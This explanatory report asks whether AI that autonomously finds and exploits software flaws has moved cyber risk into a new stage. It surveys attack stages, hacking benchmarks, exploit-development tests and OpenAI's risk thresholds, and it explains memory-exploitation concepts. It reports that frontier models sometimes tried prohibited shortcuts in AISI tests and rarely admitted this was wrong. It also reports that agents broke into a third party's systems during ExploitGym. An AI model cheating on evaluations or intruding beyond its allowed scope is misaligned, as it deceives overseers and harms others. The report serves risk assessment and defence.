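# AI that finds and exploits software flaws on its own, as a sign that cyber risk has entered a new stage

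## How software is attacked, and what would count as a sign of a new stage

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, and whatever depends on them, from people who have no right to use them. Attackers mostly get in through mistakes, such as an error in a program's code, a careless setting, or an employee opening the wrong attachment. AI models like those behind ChatGPT can now find errors in code and write programs that exploit them, which until recently took a trained specialist. Defenders use this ability to fix software before anyone attacks it. Attackers use AI too. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on a catalogue, compiled by Google's threat analysts, of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

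Few people doubt that AI that finds and exploits software flaws on its own adds to cyber risk. People disagree about whether it has only given attackers more of what they already had, or has moved the risk into a new stage, where old assumptions about who can attack what no longer hold.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw, in the code or elsewhere, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The glossary entry *vulnerability*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists more than a dozen official definitions, and most of them cover an organisation's security procedures and internal controls as well as its software. For example, a database that accepts "admin" as its password has a vulnerability even if its programmers made no mistake.

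Brooklyn College's *Information Security* lecture notes define an exploit as a tool, such as a piece of software, that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are different jobs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, illustrates the difference with a buffer overflow. Suppose a program sets aside room for a 100-character name but never checks the length. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, where the program may keep the address of the next instruction it will run. Spotting the missing check is discovery, while exploit development is working out exactly which characters to send so that the spill makes the program do something useful to an attacker. A clumsy attempt just crashes the program, and some flaws never allow anything worse than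 a crash.

A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. The makers cannot write one for a vulnerability they do not know about, and such a vulnerability is called a zero-day because they have had zero days to fix it. (NIST's definition of *zero day attack* also covers unknown flaws in hardware and firmware.) Once the makers have disclosed or fixed the vulnerability, it becomes an n-day, meaning that it has been publicly known for some number of days. It remains open on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch, and there can be a great many of these. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of flaws, lists reducing the number of unpatched machines as quickly as possible among the goals of vulnerability response. A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old version of the program with the new one can show them where the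 flaw was.

Attackers most want an exploit to give them arbitrary code execution, the power to run any program they like on someone else's machine. Modern systems try to limit what an attacker can do with that power. A web browser runs code from every page its user visits, so browser makers confine the code to a sandbox, where it cannot reach the user's files or other programs. Operating systems also limit what each account can do. An ordinary user can change a few things, while the administrator's account, called root on Linux and similar systems, can change everything. Getting from an ordinary account to root is called privilege escalation. An attacker who faces all these defences needs to use several exploits in sequence, which is known as a chain.

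OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about an OpenAI model then awaiting release, gives an example of each kind of escape. In one, the browser opened a web file, and the model's exploit chain broke out of the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In the other, the model combined several operating system flaws to get from an unprivileged account to root. Both systems were hardened targets, meaning that they had modern protections, were actively maintained and were built to resist such attacks.

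### An intrusion from start to finish

An exploit is only one part of an attack. Security teams widely use a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an intrusion into seven stages. In an invented example, a gang wants to extort money from a haulage firm.

The gang begins with reconnaissance. It reads the firm's job advertisements, which mention the software in use, and scans the internet for the firm's machines. One of them, a server that lets staff log in from home, runs last year's version of its software. In the weaponisation stage, the gang packages an exploit for an n-day in that version with a program of its own. Delivery means getting the package to the target. The gang sends it straight to the server, though many other attacks use email. In the exploitation stage, the exploit uses the flaw to run the gang's program. During installation, the program sets itself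 to start whenever the server does, so that the gang keeps its access after a reboot. The program then contacts a computer that the gang controls and waits for orders, a stage called command and control.

The seventh stage, actions on objectives, covers everything the gang came to do, and it involves many steps. The login server holds nothing worth stealing, so the gang has to look around, find an administrator's stored password and use it to move to other machines until it reaches the customer records and the dispatch system. It copies the records out, encrypts the dispatch system so that no lorry can leave the yard, and demands payment. MITRE ATT&CK, a second widely used scheme, describes what attackers do in more detail. Three of its terms are useful here: initial access for getting in, lateral movement for moving between machines, and exfiltration for copying the data out.

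Defenders can break the sequence at any step. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call a step where attackers tend to get stuck a bottleneck. They measure its difficulty by the time, labour and specialised knowledge it takes, and by how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Discovering a single zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. Such demands have kept sophisticated attacks in the hands of a few well-funded groups, and Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI's main danger in this field is that it could sharply reduce these demands. They found no such reduction when they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now long outdated. The model solved 12 of 50 challenges and none of the hard ones, and they concluded that AI was giving attackers speed and volume rather than anything disruptive, which is a fair description of the old stage.

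### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, instructions and a memory. The model writes a command, such as one that lists the services running on a machine. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result, then the model reads it and writes another command. This can go on for thousands of rounds. A model that plans and acts on what it finds in this way is called an agent.

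Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about three-quarters of an English word, and a token budget is the number of tokens an agent may use in one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, places agents on simulated networks, where they must find the whole attack path on their own. For these tests, Epoch AI used results from runs of 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, except for GPT-4o, an older model that stopped making progress well before a limit of 10 million tokens.

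Extra computing helps only a model that can use it, but a capable model that fails with a little computing may succeed with more. Some tests count a task as solved if any one of 16 attempts works. That measure suits an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but it greatly overstates the chances of one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

### What makes an observation a stage marker

A stage marker is an observation that is much more likely if cyber risk has entered a new stage than if it has not. News about AI and hacking arrives almost weekly, and most of it sounds like evidence of a new stage, but whether it is depends on this comparison.

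An example with invented numbers shows why the second half of that definition matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the new stage has begun. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit this belief, 200 are in the new stage and 800 are in the old one. Suppose also that people would see a certain sign 90% of the time in the new stage and 60% of the time in the old. The sign would then appear in 180 of the new-stage worlds and 480 of the old-stage worlds, or 660 in total. Since 180 out of 660 is about 27%, seeing the sign should raise the person's estimate only from 20% to about 27%.

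If the sign appeared only 5% of the time in the old stage and everything else stayed the same, it would turn up in 40 old-stage worlds instead of 480. Of the 220 worlds with the sign, 180 would then be in the new stage, or about 82%. This share rises only because the sign is less likely in the old stage, since it is as likely in the new stage as before. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign in the new stage divided by the probability of seeing it in the old one. The ratio is 1.5 in the weak case and 18 in the strong one.

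A yearly report that attempted break-ins are up would be a weak sign, because it would be expected even in an ordinary year. Weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. Ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the same 20% to about 94%. Ten test scores from one model are far from independent, because a model that does well on one hacking test tends to do well on the next, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single score.

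The absence of a sign is also evidence. If people would see the sign 90% of the time in the new stage and 5% of the time in the old, not seeing it lowers a 20% probability that the new stage has begun to below 3%. This holds only if somebody would have noticed the sign, and successful spies take care to hide their attacks.

No one can look up the old-stage figure, because it is a judgement about what would have happened without the change. Of two people who agree on every fact, one could put it at 5% and the other at 60%, and they would reach very different conclusions.

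### Three ways the risk could change in kind

"A new stage" is too vague to test. There are at least three different things it could mean.

The most obvious sign is that no step of an attack needs a human expert any more. In the haulage example, somebody had to pick the exploit, make it work on that particular server and understand an unfamiliar network from the inside. If an agent can do all of this, one person with a grudge and access to the agent can do what once took a gang. Automation alone is not enough. The Morris worm of 1988 spread across the early internet with nobody at the keyboard, but a skilled programmer had written all of its tricks in advance, and it could not invent new ones when those failed. Automating six of the seven stages is not enough either, because the attacker still needs an expert for the seventh. A superb result on one stage is therefore weak evidence, and a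 complete intrusion without help is much stronger.

Attacks could also become more numerous. Today the number of serious attacks is limited by the supply of skilled people, who take years to train and can only do so much in a day, whereas computing time can be rented by the hour. If money for computing became the limit instead, attackers could go after thousands of small targets that aren't worth an expert's time. Even an agent that succeeds only once in fifty tries could be worth running. At a hypothetical $50 a try, each break-in would cost $2,500, which is cheap if the average victim pays more. Other limits would remain, such as the need to collect and launder ransoms, so the sign to look for is attacks growing with spending on computing while the number of skilled attackers stays about the same.

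Hardened targets might also start falling to zero-days, flaws that defenders don't yet know about. An organisation that patches promptly and runs modern protections has been fairly safe from everyone except the few groups that hold zero-days, and those groups use them sparingly because they are hard to replace. If zero-days became easy to find, such organisations would lose that safety, because they would have no patch to install. Epoch AI uses the phrase "a new regime of cybersecurity" for a milder change, in which owners would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available. Faster patching protects against known flaws (n-days), but it helps against a zero-day only if defenders find the flaw before attackers do. Defenders can use the same models to search for it.

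Any of these changes could happen without the others. Mediocre AI agents could rob thousands of poorly secured small firms without putting a well-defended bank at greater risk. A national intelligence service whose experts use AI to find zero-days could break into that bank even if amateurs were no more capable than before.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI has tried to define such a line in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. The framework sets out two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. Both refer to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

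Under the policy, a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

Critical also has two conditions, and either is enough. The first is that a model with tools can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is that, when somebody gives it nothing more than a broad aim, it can work out a novel way to attack hardened targets and carry out the whole attack itself.

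A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. For a Critical model, the 2025 text required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI uses its High level to mark a difference of degree and its Critical level to mark a difference in kind. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High abilities amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical ones introduce unprecedented pathways. OpenAI describes the Critical kind of risk as a "qualitatively new threat vector" that has "no ready precedent". Where it draws the line is debatable. Automating whole operations and overcoming the shortage of skilled people both belong mostly to High, so OpenAI's scheme treats them as increases in existing risk. Only hardened targets and novel attacks bring a model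 to Critical. Someone who thinks a thousandfold rise in attacks by unskilled people would itself be a change in kind should draw the line lower.

The wording also leaves much to judgement, because it includes no number for "many" and no explanation of how "hardened" differs from "reasonably hardened". A model can qualify as Critical by writing exploits, even if it has never broken into a network. Both levels describe what a model can do, so a model may reach either level while its safeguards hold and no attacker gains anything.

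OpenAI set the wording of its Critical conditions before it had a model to apply them to, which makes them a better test than conditions written to fit a result. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated the conditions unchanged in August, when the company had rated its earlier models no higher than High. They were still the same in September, when OpenAI judged that Astra had met them. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* is much looser. It describes the risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers to entry or increasing the possible impact, and a model could do either gradually.

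The stricter wording may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Both labels were still in use in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026).

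## Hacking puzzles, and what it means that models now solve them

Much of the early evidence on AI and hacking comes from capture-the-flag tasks, which copy the format of human hacking contests. Each puzzle has a program, web page or encrypted file with a deliberate weakness, and a hidden string of characters, the flag, that a player should be able to reach only by exploiting that weakness. Scoring is easy because a program compares the string the player submits with the correct one, and nobody has to judge the quality of the attack.

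*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* describes an easy puzzle from InterCode-CTF, a set that appeared in late 2023 and reuses material from picoCTF, an online platform for high-school and other students. A server encrypts messages by combining them with a string of secret bits, but its programmer mistakenly used the same bits every time. The combining operation, XOR, gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, so applying it twice with the same bits restores the original. Suppose the flag is 1011 and the secret is 0110. The server displays the encrypted flag, 1101. The player sends in a message, say 1100, and gets back 1010. XOR-ing those two gives the secret, 0110, and XOR-ing the secret with the encrypted flag gives 1011. Real flags are longer, but the same method works. Each model in the study had 15 tool calls to find the flag before the attempt counted as a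 failure.

Harder sets of puzzles followed, including Cybench, which takes its challenges from contests held from 2022 to 2024. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 89% of its attempts at Cybench. Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded in all 30 of its attempts at each challenge, and Mythos Preview succeeded in all 10 of its attempts at each. Anthropic now considers Cybench saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

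### AISI's four levels

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a private suite of puzzles at four levels of difficulty, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines by the experience a human would need. The suite had 96 tasks in July 2026. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the number at each level. The last column below shows how Mythos Preview did in April 2026, with the token budget for each attempt. The expert figure is from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the other three are approximate figures from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

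| Level | Human experience | Typical person | Tasks (of 70) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | little or none in security | data analyst, engineer | 18 | 95% (2.5 million tokens) |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | opportunistic criminal | 25 | 85% (2.5 million) |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | ransomware developer | 19 | 93% (50 million) |
| Expert | 10 years or more | veteran of attack and defence | 8 | 73% (50 million) |

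Surprisingly, Mythos Preview seems to do better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice ones, probably because it had 20 times as many tokens for the practitioner tasks.

AISI scores a model at each level by having it attempt every task several times, then averaging the success rates across tasks. The advanced tasks, which AISI wrote with the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking encryption and unpacking disguised malware, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

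### From beginner tasks to expert ones

In late 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice tasks. The figure was just over 10% in early 2024 and about 50% by late 2025, according to AISI. No model solved any expert tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

Other tests from the same period gave similar results. OpenAI's own capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite contests against people. In one of the year's hardest, it came 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competition and one place behind the team that ranked third in the world. Such contests are a useful check on the fixed test suites because the puzzles are normally new, so a model is unlikely to have seen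 the answers.

Soon after the Mythos Preview result, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It reported expert scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, which it had earlier scored at 73%. Neither The Decoder nor Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* explains the drop. The two new scores, along with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, which is what 21 expert tasks with five attempts each would produce. On that reading, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times, and the earlier 73% would be 77 successes. If AISI reran the tests, a difference of five successes could easily be luck, because with 105 attempts and a true success rate near 70%, the standard error from chance alone can be as large as 4.5 percentage points. AISI may also have changed the tasks, since Digital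 Watch says the later scores come from an "advanced suite", which may differ slightly from the set that produced the 73%.

GPT-5.5's lead of three points is no more meaningful. AISI calculates its margins of error by treating each task as one observation, so they depend on the number of tasks rather than the number of attempts. If the success rates on 21 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible for a mix of easy and hard tasks, the standard error would be 0.4/√21, or about nine percentage points. It does matter that a second company's model reached this level so soon. AISI interprets this as a sign that hacking ability is coming as a by-product of general gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

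Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are a few months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months in 2025. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI warns that these results do not show whether open-weight models will soon match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

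The newest scores are for GPT-6 Astra, which did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three of Irregular's suites in the firm's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. One suite consists of well-defined challenges. Another uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no known route to the goal. On that suite, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time on the easy challenges and 30% on the medium ones, compared with about 15% on both for GPT-5.6 Sol.

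### Measuring ability in hours

The percentage of tasks a model solves depends on which tasks are in the suite, and it can't rise above 100. AISI therefore also reports a time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains where the numbers come from. AISI gives every task a human completion time. For over a third of the tasks it timed experts doing them, and for the rest it relies on experts' estimates. It then records how often a model solves each task, and fits an S-shaped curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A standard form of this curve is

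p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how fast performance drops. Take an invented model with h = 64 minutes and k = 1. Its odds of success are even on a 64-minute task, and they double each time the task gets half as long. At 32 minutes they are two to one, and at 16 minutes they are four to one, which is 80%. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 16. AISI uses the stricter 80% figure, and by that measure it put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes.

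The time a task takes people is a rough guide to how hard it will be for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that are quick for people but easily do others that people find hard.

AISI plots the best models' horizons against time to estimate how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it estimated eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes after a year at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. Part of the revision may be due to better measurement, because the eight-month trend in AISI's report used experts' estimates of how long tasks take humans.

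Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trend lines. AISI said it was too early to tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months AISI calculated from results by METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on general software work.

### The token cap

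All these horizons come from tests that limited a model to 2.5 million tokens per task, or a little under two million words. AISI knows this limit is low, but keeps it so that new models face the same conditions as old ones, and because without it the best models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate a horizon. The formula finds h from the point where a model goes from succeeding to failing. If a model solves everything up to the longest task in the suite, which is 12 hours, an h of 100 hours fits the results about as well as an h of 1,000.

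The cap affects long tasks most, because they generally need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a rule of thumb that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work, though individual tasks vary widely. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so cost would hardly stop an attacker from going far beyond AISI's cap.

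According to AISI, the 80% horizon of the best models rises from roughly two hours to 14 when the token budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI could only get a figure at the larger budget by adding a penalty to the curve-fitting, which generally keeps a fit from producing extreme values. Unless AISI has added tasks longer than the 12-hour maximum it reported earlier, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted. Progress also looks faster at the larger budget, where AISI's trend line for the past year's models is about 60% steeper. If the 4.7-month doubling time shortened in proportion, it would be about three months.

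Better scaffolds have a similar effect. When AISI improved the instructions and tools around one leading model, its success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

### Six out of six

The suite contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with the cap in place. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

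Six tasks are too few to show that these models almost never fail at a day's work. Suppose each task counts as one attempt and the six are a random sample of all long hacking tasks. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is p, its chance of solving all six is p^6, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.61. So a model that fails nearly four long tasks in ten would still get a perfect score one time in 20, and a perfect score can't rule out such a model at 95% confidence. Repeating the same six tasks doesn't help much, because it only shows how reliable the model is on those six. To rule out a success rate below 80%, AISI would need 14 different long tasks with no failures, and to rule out one below 95% it would need 59.

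The uncertainty is greater than this, since the six tasks aren't a random sample and AISI has only a few human timings for them. The true rate could also be 100%. A model that can only just do a day's work might get the same score as one that can do a month's work.

### Flags that a model did not earn

A model can produce the right flag without solving the puzzle, for example if it saw the answer in its training data. InterCode-CTF is especially exposed to this because it is old and public. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that put the rate of solution leakage for one frontier model at about 14%. Test designers can switch to puzzles that came out after a model's training ended, as Cybench did, but this works only until the next models train on those too.

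Shi and colleagues try to avoid the problem by setting tasks whose answers nobody has published. Their agents get the source code of a real program and must write an input that makes a particular version of it run a particular branch of the code. The best model they tested, Qwen3.8-Max, succeeded on 55% of these tasks even when it could check how close it was getting. They did not test the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so this score can't show how much of those models' success on older puzzles comes from memory. AISI's suite is less exposed to this problem than public sets because its tasks are private.

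In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined sometimes tried prohibited shortcuts in AISI's hacking tests without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was not a reliable check.

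These are rates of attempted cheating, and most of AISI's scores are probably still valid. AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing a result, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheat has counted towards a published score. Expert scores would be the most at risk if a cheat were missed, because a model has more reason to look for a shortcut when it can't find the proper solution. AISI says that cheating significantly affected another tester's results, in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

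### Saturation as evidence

Once a test is saturated, it can no longer show which of two models is better, or how fast the best ones are improving. Evaluators then write harder tests, but these take a long time to build and may soon be saturated too. AISI spent five months on its newest and hardest test, a simulated company network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes, however, that no human defenders were watching the network.

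A near-perfect score on these puzzles gives a minimum estimate of a model's ability. Leaked answers and shortcuts might account for some of the successes, but they don't easily explain why scores rose on public sets, on private ones and in live contests within about a year. The best models can do most self-contained hacking jobs that a specialist with several years' experience could do. How much more they can do is unknown, because they already solve nearly all the puzzles used to test them.

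The minimum applies only to puzzles, though. Someone facing a capture-the-flag task knows that the target has a weakness worth exploiting, which is a large hint that real attackers don't get. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also lists limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among the format's weaknesses.

A high puzzle score is therefore weak evidence that cyber risk has entered a new stage. Models would almost certainly solve these puzzles if AI had brought on that stage, but they might well solve them in the old stage too. If the chance of high scores were 99% in the new stage and 70% in the old (both figures are invented), seeing high scores would raise a 20% belief in the new stage only to about 26%, while seeing low scores would cut it to below 1%. Until April 2025, no model could solve an expert task, which was a good reason to think the new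 stage had not begun.

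## Tests of turning a known flaw into a working attack

Hacking puzzles use weaknesses that somebody planted. A more realistic test starts from a flaw found in real software, usually one that the makers have already fixed, and measures how far a model can get towards a working exploit. Attackers who use n-days, or publicly known flaws, start from the same point.

### Between a crash and control

Most of the flaws in these tests are memory errors. A program keeps its data in numbered locations in memory, and a memory error lets an input make the program read or change locations it shouldn't. For example, an overlong name can spill past the space set aside for it. The program usually crashes, because it tries to use a scrambled value as an address and the operating system shuts it down when the address turns out to be invalid. A crash can take a service offline, but the attacker gains nothing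 else from it.

To go further, the attacker has to gain control over damage that is so far random. Security researchers call a dependable ability of this kind a primitive, such as the ability to read the contents of a memory location or write a chosen number there. The first primitives usually work only in a small region. The attacker uses them to build broader ones, until the attacker can read and write anywhere in the program's memory. In a control-flow hijack, the attacker then alters the program's record of what to do next, so that the processor jumps to a location the attacker chose. The last step, arbitrary code execution, is to have the processor run the attacker's own instructions from that location.

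Modern systems defend against each step. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves the parts of a program to new locations every time it starts. If there are 2^28 possible positions, a blind guess succeeds once in about 268 million tries, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program, so the attacker first has to get the program to leak an address. A stack canary is a secret number stored next to the address where the program will continue after its current task. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the number, and the program stops when the number is wrong. V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, has a heap sandbox that isolates the memory holding a web page's objects, and the browser's process sandbox surrounds the whole engine.

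Attacking a target with these protections off is much easier than attacking a hardened one, so each score below depends on which protections were on.

### Reproducing a crash

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) collects 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. The flaws all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and records which ones cause errors. A model gets the unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The input must crash the old version but not the patched one, since a crash in both would come from a different flaw. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

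CyberGym can measure only whether an AI can make a program crash. Its programs include sanitizers, which are checks that halt a program at its first memory error. These checks make the scoring reliable, but they would also halt an exploit before it did anything, so it hardly matters whether protections such as ASLR are on.

Wang and colleagues' best result was 22%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. In April 2026, with one attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% on the full set and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%, according to Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card. Epoch AI suspects that 83% is close to the maximum, because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw and the instructions don't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts. When any crash counts, the best models succeed more than 95% of the time.

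Part of the rise may come from models remembering published reports of the flaws. Wang and colleagues compared each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended and found no significant difference, but the later groups were small. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the 142 newer ones. That gap could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a real effect of up to about eight percentage points. Every flaw in the set was public by April 2025, so the comparison can't be made for models whose training data ends later.

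*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of whether models can do more than crash a program. The researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data comes into a program, in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. The model had to find a flaw for itself. The researchers graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, a complete control-flow hijack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten complete hijacks, each in a different, fully patched program.

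Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many ordinary crashes as the older models and achieved ten hijacks, while they achieved none. Most of its advantage seems to be in turning crashes into hijacks, which CyberGym doesn't measure. Ten hijacks in 7,000 runs is a low rate, but many of the entry points may have had no exploitable flaw.

### Exploits with the protections off

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit flaws it had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. In several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, it produced two working exploits. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced a working exploit 181 times. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of registers, the small stores of data inside the processor, but did not produce a working exploit.

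According to the system card, Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 groups for the repeat and ran five attempts from each. Of these 250 attempts, 181 succeeded, a rate of 72%. A successful exploit had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. The comparison with Opus 4.6's two exploits is rough, because Anthropic turned the experiment into a fixed test only afterwards, but a difference in set-up could hardly explain so large a gap.

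The tests targeted Firefox's JavaScript engine inside a program that imitates part of the browser but lacks its process sandbox and other outer defences. Anthropic had called Opus 4.6's exploits "crude" for this reason, and the same applies to Mythos Preview's. In a real browser, an attacker who used one of these exploits would still be confined to the sandbox.

Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful attempts used the same two bugs, even when they started from different groups of crashes. When Anthropic reran the test without those two bugs, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, an unofficial transcription of the system card's charts. In total, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

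Mythos Preview kept returning to the same two bugs, so its 181 successes show how reliably it can exploit an easy bug, rather than how many bugs it can exploit. This was a sensible strategy, because an attacker needs just one good bug and choosing the best of a large batch is part of an attacker's work. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs. From reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that the model had identified them as promising, couldn't exploit them, and had more success once it explored the others.

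*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to CyberGym, covers many more flaws, with 898 drawn from ordinary programs, V8, and the kernel at the core of Linux. A model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to obtain a secret string that only unauthorised code could reach. An AI judge then checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw. In the main test, the ordinary programs ran without ASLR or stack canaries, V8 ran without ASLR or its heap sandbox, and the kernel ran without the corresponding protections.

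Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model managed more than 15. Mythos Preview also reached the secret 69 times, and GPT-5.5 90 times, by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. Wang and colleagues exclude these cases to compare models on the same flaws, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. With these cases included, the two models are almost level, at 226 and 210.

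Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws allow code execution. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that they estimated 60–70% do with the protections off. If 65% do, Mythos Preview exploited 27% of the exploitable flaws, rather than 17% of the whole set. It would also have exploited more with more time. In a longer test with a six-hour limit, it was still producing new exploits well after the second hour, whereas Opus 4.6 produced about 15 in the first half hour and almost none after that.

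The companies' safeguards were off in these tests. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. The researchers used ordinary prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would stop a user trying to get round them. Such tests also need other safeguards, since OpenAI acknowledges that agents working through ExploitGym have broken into a third party's systems.

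### Exploits with the protections on

Wang and colleagues then reran every successful case with the standard protections on. The table shows how many flaws the two best models exploited before and after.

| Software | Flaws | Mythos Preview, off | Mythos Preview, on | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
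| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
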